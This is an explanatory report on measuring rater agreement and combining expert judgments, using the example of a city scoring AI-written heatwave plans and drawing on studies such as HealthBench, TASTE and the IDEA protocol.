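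Low agreement can come from plans that are too similar in quality. Suppose the noise in the planners' ratings has a variance of 0.4. If the plans range from dreadful to excellent, with a variance of 1.2, the single-rater ICC is 1.2/1.6, or 0.75. If staff first remove all the weak plans, so that the variance between plans falls to 0.1, the ICC drops to 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, even though the planners are just as careful as before.

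Organisers can produce the opposite effect by choosing plans that differ a lot in quality. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, normally gives mostly high scores, but it tested its raters on a sample balanced across score levels and describes this as a stricter test. That is probably right for exact agreement, which is easy when almost everything deserves top marks. But a wider spread of quality usually raises correlations and Krippendorff's alpha, so for those measures the test may well be easier. The city should measure agreement on the kind of plans it will have to judge.

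### What to report

The organisers should report the raw table first. For pass-or-fail verdicts, this table contains the four counts. Kowalska and colleagues recommend publishing several indices beside kappa, and readers can calculate all of them from those counts. For scores from 1 to 5, the organisers should publish every planner's score for every plan, with names removed, or at least a table for each pair of planners showing how often they gave each combination of scores.

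The organisers should also report which coefficient they used and its exact form. If they report an ICC of 0.8, readers need to know whether it measures agreement or consistency, whether it describes one planner or an average of several, how many were averaged, and which plans were included. For weighted kappa, readers need the weights. The organisers should choose the coefficient before they see the scores, so they aren't tempted to pick the most flattering one.

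The coefficient also needs a confidence interval. In the physiotherapy study, the ICC of 0.559 had a 95% interval from 0.258 to 0.899, so the examiners' agreement could have been very poor or very good. As a rule of thumb, Koo and Li suggest at least three raters and 30 varied items, far more items than the ten heat plans. If one AI system wrote many of the plans, they may share strengths and mistakes, and an interval calculated as if they were unrelated will be too narrow. Kowalska and colleagues had this problem with dogs' left and right eyes, and suggest resampling whole dogs instead of single eyes. The city could likewise resample groups of related plans.

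For the first set of 100 plans, assuming the plans are unrelated, the report could read: "Both planners passed 80 plans and both failed 5. Planner A alone passed 8 and Planner B alone passed 7. Agreement was 85%, and Cohen's kappa was 0.31 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.58). The planners agreed on 5 of the 20 plans that at least one of them failed."

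## Finding the sources of disagreement and setting the number of experts

A low coefficient shows the city that its planners disagree, but not why, and the remedy depends on the reason. If a few planners are simply stricter than the rest, describing the scale better may be enough. If each planner likes different plans, the city needs more planners or a clearer idea of what it wants from a plan.

### Running a noise audit

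A *noise audit* measures how much people who do the same job disagree about the same cases. It needs no answer key, because when two people give different answers to the same case, at least one of them is wrong. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe the procedure in an appendix to *Noise*, and The Uncertainty Project's *Noise Audit* summarises it.

A project team first writes invented cases that resemble the real work. This is the most important step, since nobody will accept the results if the cases look artificial. Before the audit starts, the team asks the organisation's leaders how much disagreement they expect, how much they would tolerate, and whether they will accept the findings. The participants then judge all the cases alone, at the same time, and afterwards answer questions about which facts mattered most. The team promises them anonymity and calls the exercise a "decision making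 study", presumably because people would judge more carefully than usual if they knew it measured disagreement.

The best-known audit took place at an insurance company, and Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019) quotes Kahneman's account. The company's specialists wrote realistic cases about insuring financial firms against fraud, and about 50 underwriters set a dollar premium for each. The measure of noise was the difference between two underwriters' premiums, divided by the average of the two.

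Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our big problem noise* gives the example of one underwriter quoting $9,500 and another $16,700. The $7,200 difference is 55% of the $13,100 average. According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, 55% was also the median difference between underwriters, and the insurer's claims adjusters differed by 43%. When Kahneman and his co-authors asked 828 senior executives in various industries how much variation they expected, the median answer was 10%. Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that an investment firm had all its analysts value the same company and found an average difference of 44%.

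These errors don't cancel out for the company. The low quote may win business that loses money, and the high one may send a customer to a competitor. A city that lets one planner approve each heat plan has a similar problem, since one planner approving a bad plan doesn't make up for another rejecting a good one.

The city would have to change a few details of the procedure. The organisers should report differences in points rather than percentages, because on a 1-to-5 scale, scores of 1 and 2 are 67% apart but scores of 4 and 5 are only 22% apart. The planners will also need several days rather than the suggested half day, because the plans are long.

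### Splitting the variance by source

The 55% doesn't show how much of the insurance company's noise was level noise and how much was pattern noise. *Generalizability theory*, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, separates the two by dividing the variance in the scores among its sources.

In generalizability theory, a *facet* is anything about the measurement that could have been different, such as the rater, the day or the wording of the form. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) treats its two facets, writing tasks and raters, as samples from larger pools. A *generalizability study* first estimates how much variance comes from each source. A *decision study* then uses those estimates to predict how reliable other designs would be, such as one with more raters.

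Suppose six planners each score the same 20 heat plans (the numbers in this example are illustrative). The organisers first subtract from each score the value expected from the plan's average and the planner's average. The variance of the remainders is 0.55.

The 20 plans' average scores have a variance of 0.49. Some of this is noise, because an average of six scores contains a sixth of the leftover variance (0.55/6, or 0.09). The remaining 0.40 comes from real differences between the plans, or at least from differences that the planners agree on. The six planners' averages have a variance of 0.078. Each is an average over 20 plans, so noise accounts for 0.55/20, or 0.028. The remaining 0.05 comes from differences in how leniently the planners score.

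| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between plans | 0.40 | 40% |
| Leniency (level noise) | 0.05 | 5% |
| Left over (pattern and occasion noise) | 0.55 | 55% |

With this much noise, two planners who score the same plan will differ by almost 0.9 points on average. Little of that difference comes from one planner being more lenient than the other, so a workshop on how strictly to use the scale would hardly help.

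The 0.55 still combines pattern and occasion noise. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, can't separate them either, because its 14,400 scores include only one for each combination of writer, task and scoring method. The city's planned repeat readings can separate the two. The difference between a planner's first and second scores contains occasion noise twice, so if those differences have a variance of 0.40, occasion noise accounts for 0.20 and pattern noise for the other 0.35.

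This matters if the organisers are considering having each planner read everything twice. Averaging two readings by the same planner would halve only the occasion noise, reducing the leftover variance from 0.55 to 0.45. Adding a second planner instead would take the same number of readings and halve all of the leftover variance, to 0.275.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) suggests recalibrating or removing a rater when raters' averages differ greatly, and looking more closely at particular items when raters disagree greatly about them. The advice is for language models that act as judges, but it seems just as sensible for planners.

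### What 186 physicians disagreed about

HealthBench is an OpenAI benchmark of medical conversations. Physicians read a conversation and an AI's reply, then decide whether the reply meets a written criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts by 186 physicians. The verdicts covered 29,511 cases, each consisting of one conversation, one reply and one criterion, and 94.1% of the cases had exactly two graders. The physicians judged the criterion met in 77.0% of verdicts and disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

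Borgohain and Mariathas divided the variance of the verdicts like this:

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Left over | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The physicians were about equally strict, so level noise was tiny. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns, disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points. The criterion matters more than the physician because some criteria are easier to meet than others.

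They interpret the 81.8% as pattern noise plus occasion noise. That can't be quite right, because their model has a term for the physician and one for the criterion but none for the case. If the physicians had agreed on every case, some replies would still have met a criterion that other replies failed, and that variation would have ended up in the remainder. The remainder would then have been 84.2% of the variance, even though there was no noise.

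A rough calculation, which is not in their paper, gives an idea of how much of the remainder is noise. Two graders who each passed 77% of cases at random would disagree on 2 × 0.77 × 0.23, or 35.4%, of them. The physicians disagreed on 22.5%, so their agreement corrected for chance is

$$1 - \frac{0.225}{0.354} \approx 0.36$$

Some cases had more than two graders, and counting disagreements between pairs of graders raises the figure to about 0.38. Chance-corrected agreement is therefore roughly 0.4.

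For pass-or-fail verdicts, this figure is also roughly the share of variance that comes from differences between cases on which physicians agree. The criterion accounts for 15.8 percentage points of that share. The other 20 or so must come from real differences between replies, and they are included in the 81.8% remainder. Subtracting them leaves about 60 points for pattern and occasion noise. Borgohain and Mariathas are still right that physicians' reactions to particular cases matter far more than their general strictness, but the physicians also agreed a good deal more than the 81.8% suggests.

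Nobody can say how those 60 points divide, because no physician graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists re-examined slides with atypia, a borderline finding, and agreed with their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. If physicians are even roughly as inconsistent about chatbot replies, a fair part of the disagreement between them comes from each physician's own inconsistency.

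### Missing information

Borgohain and Mariathas also looked for features that would predict which cases the physicians would dispute, but most were of little use. The criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement, and no two medical specialties differed significantly. A model that used numerical representations of the full text did no better than guessing.

One feature, the kind of uncertainty in each conversation, did make a clear difference. Physicians had agreed on labels for it in a separate process, and these labels were available for 8,526 cases.

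| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing information more than doubled the odds of a dispute, while genuine medical ambiguity made no detectable difference. Perhaps physicians can agree that a reply should admit that the medicine is unsettled, even if they would treat the patient differently. But when the conversation leaves out the patient's age or medication, each physician has to guess the missing details, and their guesses may differ.

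Nobody added the missing facts to see whether disagreement fell, so missing context may not be the cause. Conversations that lack context may also come with criteria that are harder to apply. The labels explain only about 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, but this figure probably understates their usefulness, because two graders are a poor measure of how disputed a case is. If half of all physicians would pass a reply, two chosen at random will still agree half the time, and no label could predict when.

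Before the city pays for more planners, it should check whether the current ones are making the same assumptions about the city. For example, a plan may rely on 40 volunteers to knock on doors. One planner assumes that the city has them and gives the plan a 4, while another assumes that it doesn't and gives it a 2. The organisers can find such differences by asking planners, after the audit, what they had to assume. They can then add the number of available volunteers to the brief, which costs almost nothing, and see whether the scores move closer together.

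### How many planners to rank the plans

Once the organisers have fixed what they can, they can use the variances to decide how many planners they need. For a ranking, the right measure is the consistency form of the ICC, which generalizability theory calls the *generalizability coefficient*. For the average of $k$ planners, it is

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{0.40}{0.40 + 0.55/k}$$

A pass mark needs the agreement form, or *index of dependability*, which adds the 0.05 for leniency to the 0.55.

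| Planners | Reliability for ranking | Reliability for a pass mark | 95% margin around a plan's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.40 | ±1.5 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.67 | ±0.9 |
| 6 | 0.81 | 0.80 | ±0.6 |
| 13 | 0.90 | 0.90 | ±0.4 |

The first few planners help the most. Going from one to six raises the reliability of the ranking by 0.39, and the next seven planners add only 0.09. The organisers can also start from the reliability $R$ they want and solve for the number of planners:

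$$k = \frac{R}{1-R} \times \frac{0.55}{0.40}$$

A reliability of 0.8 takes 5.5 planners, so six, and 0.9 takes 12.4, so thirteen.

Even six planners can't reliably separate two plans of similar quality. The difference between two plans' averages has a standard error of √(2 × 0.55/6), or 0.43, so a gap of less than about 0.8 points could easily be noise. A reliability of 0.81 means the panel can usually tell the good plans from the bad ones, but the plan in first place may not be better than the one in second.

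The variances are also uncertain because the pilot had only 20 plans. A 95% interval for the single-planner reliability of 0.42 would run from roughly 0.24 to 0.65. The number of planners needed for a reliability of 0.8 could therefore be anywhere from three to thirteen, with six as the best guess. A larger pilot would narrow this range, as would recalculating the variances once the first real scores are available.

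### A panel whose members barely agree

A large enough panel can produce a stable ranking even if its members hardly agree. *TASTEBENCH* (Thomas, Patnaik and colleagues, 2026) uses ratings of 215 plant-based foods, such as burgers and yogurts, by consumers with no training in tasting. Each person tasted some of the products in a category and rated how similar they were to the animal product. Every food received at least 100 ratings.

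Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.077. When two people had tasted the same two foods, they put them in the same order 54.7% of the time, and coin tosses would manage 50%. Larger groups did better:

| Who ranks the two foods | How often they match the panel's average |
|---|---|
| The median panelist | 65.0% |
| Three panelists together | 68.5% |
| Five panelists together | 72.5% |

Thomas and colleagues split the panelists into halves and compared the two halves' average rankings. The reliability was 0.825, so the panel as a whole was fairly stable.

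The formula used for the planners shows how averaging many tasters can produce a reliable score even when they agree this weakly. If we treat alpha as the reliability of a single taster, the average of 100 tasters should have a reliability of about 0.89. It would take about 48 tasters to reach the reliability of 0.8 that the city gets with six planners.

Thomas and colleagues have good reason to want that average, because a food company sells to consumers in general and needs to know their average opinion. It is less clear that the city wants the average planner's opinion. If planners agreed as little as these tasters, 48 of them would give the city a stable ranking, but the organisers should first ask whether the planners know anything about the question. A stable ranking wouldn't show that they do, since Tetlock's political experts could probably also have produced a stable average.

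### How many plans to compare the two systems

The calculation changes if the city wants to know which AI system writes better plans. If it can afford 360 ratings, it could have six planners rate each of 60 plans, three rate each of 120, or one rate each of 360, with half the plans from each system.

If each planner reads equally many plans from both systems, leniency cancels out. With $n$ plans per system and $k$ planners per plan, the difference between the systems' averages has a standard error of

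$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{2\left(\frac{0.40}{n} + \frac{0.55}{nk}\right)}$$

The first term is the chance variation in the plans each system wrote, and the second is the noise in the ratings. This assumes that the plans are unrelated and that plans from the same system vary as much as those in the pilot.

| Design | Variance from the choice of plans | Variance from rating noise | Standard error | Chance of detecting a true gap of 0.3 |
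|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 plans, six ratings each | 0.027 | 0.006 | 0.18 | 38% |
| 120 plans, three ratings each | 0.013 | 0.006 | 0.14 | 58% |
| 360 plans, one rating each | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.10 | 83% |

Rating noise contributes the same amount in every row because errors average out over all the ratings, and there are always 360. Reading more plans also reduces the other term. The best design for judging the systems is therefore the worst for judging a single plan, with a reliability of 0.42. If a planner rates one plan too harshly, this has little effect on the system's result because the system has 179 other plans.

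*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) reached the same conclusion with real ratings. For each of 181 documents, three professional translators had marked errors in the output of 13 to 15 machine-translation systems. Riley and colleagues simulated many smaller studies from these ratings and checked how often every significant difference in one study pointed the same way in another. With a fixed number of ratings, they recommend using one translator per item and as many items as possible.

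In the same study, translators agreed much more on the overall ranking of the systems than on their ranking for a single document. Kendall's tau measures this agreement, and is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. For translations from English into Chinese, two translators' rankings of the systems had an average tau of 0.29 on single documents but 0.85 over all the documents they shared. For German, the figures were 0.40 and 0.69.

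Two more of their recommendations would be easy for the city to follow. The same planner should read both systems' plans for a given brief, so that a planner who dislikes one type of neighbourhood scheme applies that dislike to both. Planners should also have equal workloads, so that a fast reader doesn't decide the result.

### When more ratings are not enough

The standard error of 0.10 is correct only if no planner generally prefers one system's plans. If planners do have such preferences, and these vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the standard error of the third design, which has six planners, rises from 0.10 to 0.16. More plans won't remove the extra error, because the same six people would be reading them. Having 24 planners read 15 plans each lowers the standard error to 0.12 without adding ratings.

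In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) show how much it can matter whether an analysis accounts for people rating more than one item. They simulated comparisons between a good model and a slightly worse one, using 350 chatbot conversations that the same 123 people had all rated for safety. In one comparison with 5,000 ratings, the p-value was 0.019 when they drew raters separately for each conversation, as if nobody had rated more than one, and 0.045 when they drew each rater together with all their ratings. In a dataset of social media comments that people had rated in batches of 20, keeping the batches together raised the number of ratings needed for a significant result from 500 to 2,500 on several measures.

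This problem is extreme with LLM judges, because evaluators often use just one. Messing analysed three models' judgments of 141 answers from a safety benchmark. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall result, and the judges' disagreements about particular answers for another 16.7%. With a single judge, adding more answers would narrow the usual confidence interval without reducing the error from the choice of judge, so the interval would miss the true value more often. Using three judges and three versions of the prompt cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. A design that cost 120 times as much reduced it by only another 5%.

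On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with an answer key, Messing found that differences between questions within the same subject accounted for 72.2% of the variance, so adding questions was the better use of resources. A small pilot is worth running because it can show evaluators which source of variance is largest in their own case.

Some studies recommend far more raters per item than Riley and colleagues do. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated comparisons of models on tasks such as spotting toxic comments, and found that the smallest sufficient set of ratings almost always had more than ten per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found advantages to collecting as many as 100 ratings per item.

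The disagreement is mostly about what to measure. Korn and Welty (2026) explain in *Building better AI benchmarks* that more items are generally better for testing whether a model matches the majority's verdict, while more raters are better for testing whether it matches the full range of opinion, since one rating can't show how divided people are. The city would need more raters per plan if it wanted to know how many emergency planners would refuse to carry it out. Even with ten planners per plan, an estimate that 30% would refuse has a standard error of about 14 percentage points.

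The city wants to choose a system and then a plan, so it can divide its ratings between the two decisions. It should use most of them to have many different plans read once each, spread over as many planners as it can recruit. A second planner should read perhaps 40 of those plans, because without overlap the organisers can't tell noise from real differences between plans. Once the city has chosen a system and narrowed its plans to a handful, six or more planners can read each one.

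## Combining the panel's judgments by averaging, discussion or weighting

Suppose six planners have read one of the remaining plans and scored it 2, 2, 3, 4, 4 and 4 (illustrative numbers). The organisers could report the average, about 3.2. They could also have the planners discuss the plan and score it again, or give more weight to planners who did well on test questions. Averaging requires no extra work, so discussion and weighting are worthwhile only if they do something averaging can't.

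### Errors that averaging leaves behind

Averaging removes errors only if they differ from planner to planner. Let $s^2$ be the variance of one planner's errors, and $r$ the correlation between two planners' errors. The sum of $n$ planners' errors then has a variance of $ns^2 + n(n-1)rs^2$, and dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of their average:

$$\text{error variance of the average} = s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right)$$

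More planners shrink the second term but not the first. Errors are correlated when, for example, most of the planners learned from the same guidance and all overrate plans that follow it. With a correlation of 0.3 (an illustrative figure), the benefit of a larger panel runs out quickly:

| Planners | Error variance, as a share of one planner's | Equivalent number of independent planners |
|---|---|---|
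| 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 0.42 | 2.4 |
| 12 | 0.36 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 3.3 |
| Unlimited | 0.30 | 3.3 |

The reliability figures from the noise audit don't reveal this problem. If all six planners overrate the same plan, the audit counts their shared error as a real difference between plans. The panel could have a reliability of 0.81 and still be only as accurate as two or three independent planners. The city can't calculate $r$ from the scores either, because it would need to know the score each plan deserved.

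But it can recruit people who are likely to make different mistakes. If a more varied panel of six brought the correlation down to 0.1, the error variance would be 0.25, which is lower than twelve similar planners could achieve. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, also recommend a diverse group. They report that 5 to 12 experts are usually enough for an equally weighted average, since outliers can distort the average of a smaller group.

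### Fifteen raters and 64 intelligence reports

Averaging is still very useful when individual raters are unreliable. After the September 11 attacks and the mistaken reports of Iraqi weapons, the US intelligence agencies adopted written standards for analysis and a rubric for checking work against them. In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) tested whether different people using the rubric would give the same scores. Fifteen raters, all with graduate training in the humanities and experience of marking essays, scored 64 reports about invented intelligence problems. They trained together for two hours, then worked alone for four days.

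The intraclass correlation for a single rater was 0.37, which is poor. For an average of three raters it was 0.61, for six 0.77 and for fifteen 0.90. The raters never discussed the reports, so the improvement came from averaging alone. Marcoci and colleagues advise using at least three raters, and they expect real intelligence reports to be harder to judge than the invented ones in their study.

Dropping the criterion about visual information, which had little to do with good reasoning in these reports, raised the figure for three raters from 0.61 to 0.76. This helped almost as much as doubling the panel.

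The raters also complained that the rubric rewarded box-ticking. One said a report had scored very well without addressing the question it was meant to answer. Averaging can't correct that if all the raters follow the rubric. Somebody has to point out the problem, which is a reason to let raters discuss the reports.

### Delphi and IDEA

The Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described in a 1963 paper, lets experts learn from each other without meeting. Each expert answers privately, and a facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers, usually with reasons. The experts then revise their answers, and the rounds continue until they agree or stop making changes. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior person to dominate, but experts may still move towards the middle just because other experts' answers are there. There are many variants, and Hanea and colleagues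 conclude that there is not yet enough evidence to show that any of them gives more reliable results.

The IDEA protocol is a modified Delphi with a real discussion and no pressure to agree. Its name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate:

1. Each expert investigates the question alone and gives a lowest plausible value, a highest one, a best estimate, and their confidence that the truth lies in that range.
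2. A facilitator shows the group everyone's estimates without names. The experts discuss their evidence and sort out different readings of the question.
3. Each expert privately makes a second estimate.
4. The facilitator averages the second estimates.

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the protocol on forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef and later compared the forecasts with monitoring data. Seventy-six people answered the first round, and 58 of them, in eight groups, stayed for the second. The discussion took place by email over ten days.

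Discussion was most useful for catching blunders. One participant had estimated that a standard two-minute survey would find 60 crown-of-thorns starfish, noticed the mistake during the discussion, and changed the answer to 0.6, much closer to the true figure of 0.14. Of the 44 people who changed at least one best estimate, 36 became more accurate overall.

The benefit to the groups was smaller. Six of the eight became slightly more accurate, but when a group's average moved, it moved in the right direction only about 52% of the time. The study had no control group that revised its answers without discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look. The average of all 58 people was no more accurate than that of a typical group of five to nine, as one would expect if their errors were correlated.

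### Why four small groups beat 1,400 people

A much larger experiment did separate the effect of discussion from the effect of answering a second time. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) asked 5,180 people in an auditorium eight general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Everyone had 20 seconds to answer each question alone. They then formed groups of five, which had one minute each to agree on answers to four of the questions. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions alone again.

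The average of four groups' agreed answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 people's first answers. But the agreed answers of one or two groups were no more accurate than the average of the same five or ten people's answers without discussion. On the four questions that nobody discussed, second answers reduced the crowd's error by less than 3%, so extra thinking time can't explain the result.

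The formula above shows how this is possible. Averaging the answers of 1,400 people removed almost all the individual noise but left the shared error. The groups' agreed answers were less biased than the average of their members' first answers, so discussion had reduced the shared error. In a follow-up with 100 people, participants said they had mostly shared arguments and reasoned together, and rated averaging their numbers much lower as a description of what they had done.

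Discussion also made answers more alike within each group and less alike between groups, so it helped to take second answers from different groups. The average of five second answers, each from a different group, was more accurate than the average of all the first answers in the auditorium.

This seems to conflict with the evidence on herding, but Navajas and colleagues note that many earlier experiments showed people others' answers without letting them discuss the reasons. The medical faculty who marked down research proposals after seeing invented scores also had no chance to discuss the reasons. A planner who hears that "the plan has no drivers on Sundays" can check the plan for that problem, but wouldn't know what to check after seeing only a stranger's score of 2.

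The result is less certain to apply to heat plans. Someone who doesn't know the height of the Eiffel Tower can estimate it from the height of a storey, and a group can recognise that as a good argument. There may be no similar argument to settle whether a plan deserves a 3 or a 4. The city can still copy the design easily by dividing six planners into two groups of three that never speak to each other. If both groups raise the same objection to a plan, the objection is less likely to be one persuasive person's opinion.

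### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

Roger Cooke's method, or the Classical Model, gives more weight to experts who have shown that they can judge how much they know. The organisers ask each expert about ten *seed questions* from the expert's field, whose answers the organisers have or will soon get. For the planners, one question might be how many people visited a neighbouring city's cooling centres on the first day of its last heatwave.

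The expert answers with a range instead of one number, typically a low figure that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle figure, and a high figure that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. Over 20 questions, about two true values should fall outside such an expert's ranges. If eight do, the expert is overconfident and gets a low *calibration* score. Because anyone could avoid this by giving enormous ranges, the method also scores *information*, which is higher for narrower ranges. The weight is

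$$w = \begin{cases} \text{calibration} \times \text{information} & \text{if calibration reaches a cutoff} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The organisers rescale the weights to sum to 1 and use them to average the experts' probability distributions for the questions that matter. The review *Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019) notes that the method can leave an expert out entirely, which may be awkward to explain to someone who spent a day taking part.

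Researchers have long disputed whether Cooke's weights beat equal weights. Cooke and a colleague compared the two in 45 studies, and Cooke's weights did better in 44. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that they scored the results on the same seed questions that had set the weights, using the same formula. This gives Cooke's weights an unfair advantage. A later update to their comparison, *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found Cooke's weights ahead in 32 of 33 newer studies, but it also reused the seed questions.

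A fairer test sets the weights with some of the seed questions and checks them on the rest. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) did this with the original 45 studies, leaving out one question at a time, to evaluate a third method. That method had a 99.9% chance of beating equal weights but only a 66% chance of beating Cooke's, which hints that Cooke's weights keep some of their advantage on new questions. Hanea and colleagues also judge that performance-based weights usually give better results, though they list whether these are worth the trouble as an open question.

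Ten questions are very few for telling experts apart. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a calculation by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. Weights probably help most when some experts are much worse than others. In a test on panels of language models, *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) found that equal averaging was competitive when all the models were strong but fragile when unreliable ones were added.

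The bigger difficulty with the heat plans is that a score from 1 to 5 has no seed questions. Hanea and colleagues say the test questions should have exactly the same format as the real ones, because skill at one kind of task may not carry over to another. The city could therefore use Cooke's method when planners estimate how many people will come to a cooling centre, but equal weights are safer for the scores. Self-ratings, colleagues' ratings and citation counts are poor substitutes for test results.

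### TASTE: ten researchers and 135 proposals

In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested discussion on work that has no answer key. They built a benchmark of how well language models judge AI safety research proposals, but first had to find out whether safety researchers agree on which proposals are good.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research prompts. Ten researchers with six months to four years of AI safety experience judged them, with four judges on each prompt. Each judge first scored the proposals alone. An overall score of 1 meant a typical language-model idea, and 5 meant an idea worthy of a full-time safety researcher. Judges also rated their confidence for each prompt as weak, medium or strong. The four judges on each prompt then discussed their disagreements in pairs, and each judge revised their own scores and confidence.

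The two pairs didn't discuss the proposals with each other, so each could check the other's work. Suppose one researcher scores proposal A above proposal B, and that preference becomes the label. The researchers in the other pair are *held-out experts* because their judgments didn't contribute to the label. The test is how often they also prefer A, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The main result is that agreement rose from 53% for all first-round judgments to 68% for confident judgments after discussion. That comparison changes two things at once, but Baig and colleagues also report the figures that separate them, for proposals written for the same prompt:

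| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgments | 53% | 49% |

Overall agreement was 53% before discussion and 49% after. Keeping only the confident judgments raised agreement by six points without any discussion. The other nine points appeared only when the researchers had discussed the proposals and felt confident afterwards.

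Those nine points could easily be chance, because each figure comes from only about 70 comparisons. Researchers could also change their confidence, so the confident judgments before and after discussion are partly different sets. And one researcher supplied about half of the confident comparisons after discussion, and that person's agreement rose only slightly, from 59% in the first round to 62%.

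Two other results favour discussion. When Baig and colleagues instead averaged the confident researchers' first scores with their partners' scores, agreement was 57%, so pooling two opinions didn't have the same effect as discussion. They also looked at pairs of proposals from different prompts that a confident researcher scored at least two points apart. Held-out experts agreed with 59% of those preferences before discussion and 79% after it.

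The most plausible interpretation is that discussion made confidence more informative. A researcher who has misread a proposal can feel very sure until a partner points out the mistake. One who still feels sure after hearing the partner's objections has better grounds for confidence. This would fit with *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, which notes that confident people are no more accurate on average, although confidence in a particular judgment may be informative.

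### What the researchers disagreed about

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had a language model, Claude Fable 5, sort 129 disagreements by their main cause:

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
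| One researcher didn't know about earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal had to answer the prompt | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

More than a third of the disagreements came from misreading, confusing text, unclear instructions or unfamiliar literature, which a short conversation or a better form can often fix. The researchers had 90 minutes for fifteen proposals, or about six minutes each, so it's not surprising they missed things. The first two causes, which account for 44% of the disagreements, are harder to resolve through discussion. In one discussion, one researcher defended a proposal as a simple and necessary first step, while the other thought it lacked novelty. By the end they understood each other, but neither changed the ranking.

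### From all the judgments to 92 pairs

For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher, after discussion, had confidently scored at least two points apart. This left 166 pairs, but a single proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 pairs.

Held-out experts agreed with 77% of the labels, not counting seven ties. For many pairs, no held-out expert had scored both proposals, so one expert's score for the first was compared with another's for the second. On the 50 pairs where one held-out expert had scored both, agreement was 83%. The 77% also depends on which pairs the cap removed, and other choices would have given between 70% and 82%.

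Discarding the unclear cases makes sense for a benchmark, because matching a label that other experts would reverse half the time proves nothing about a model. But the 77% then covers only the comparisons that passed both filters, about one in twenty among proposals for the same prompt. Across all such comparisons, the researchers agreed no more often than chance after discussion. Someone choosing which of two decent proposals to fund will usually face a case like the discarded ones, where the 77% doesn't apply.

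Even for clear cases, the figure may be a little high, because the researchers tested their filters on the same judgments. Agreement was much lower when only four of the ten researchers judged 24 more prompts under a slightly different procedure. Agreement among ten people from two organisations also isn't evidence that the preferred proposals would lead to better research.

The best of the 19 models tested, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal in 60% of the pairs. With so few pairs, that is only just distinguishable from guessing. It got 69% right when the proposals answered different prompts, which implies it got only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right. The models seem to have focused on how well each proposal answered the prompt, although the rubric told them not to. So the gap between 60% and 77% partly reflects a specific and perhaps fixable mistake, and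 neither number measures how models compare with researchers on close calls.

### When to publish a split verdict

An average can mislead when planners want different things from a plan, as it did with the two psychiatrists who had different standards. Hanea and colleagues note that experts sometimes belong to such different schools of thought that a decision-maker is better off seeing several estimates than one.

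The six scores at the start of this section, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4 and 4, might be a case of this, but six noisy scores will often seem to form two groups by chance. The organisers should first let the planners discuss the plan and correct any misreadings. If the gap remains, they can compare the planners' reasons and check whether the same people divide in the same way over other plans. Three planners who mark down every plan that depends on volunteers have a consistent view, but if the three disliked this plan for unrelated reasons, they probably don't, and the average is fine.

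A real split doesn't always need a prominent place in the report. If the city will adopt any plan that scores at least 2, both camps would approve this one, and a footnote is enough. If the pass mark is 3, the decision depends on whose view counts, and an average of 3.2 would hide that from the people who have to decide.

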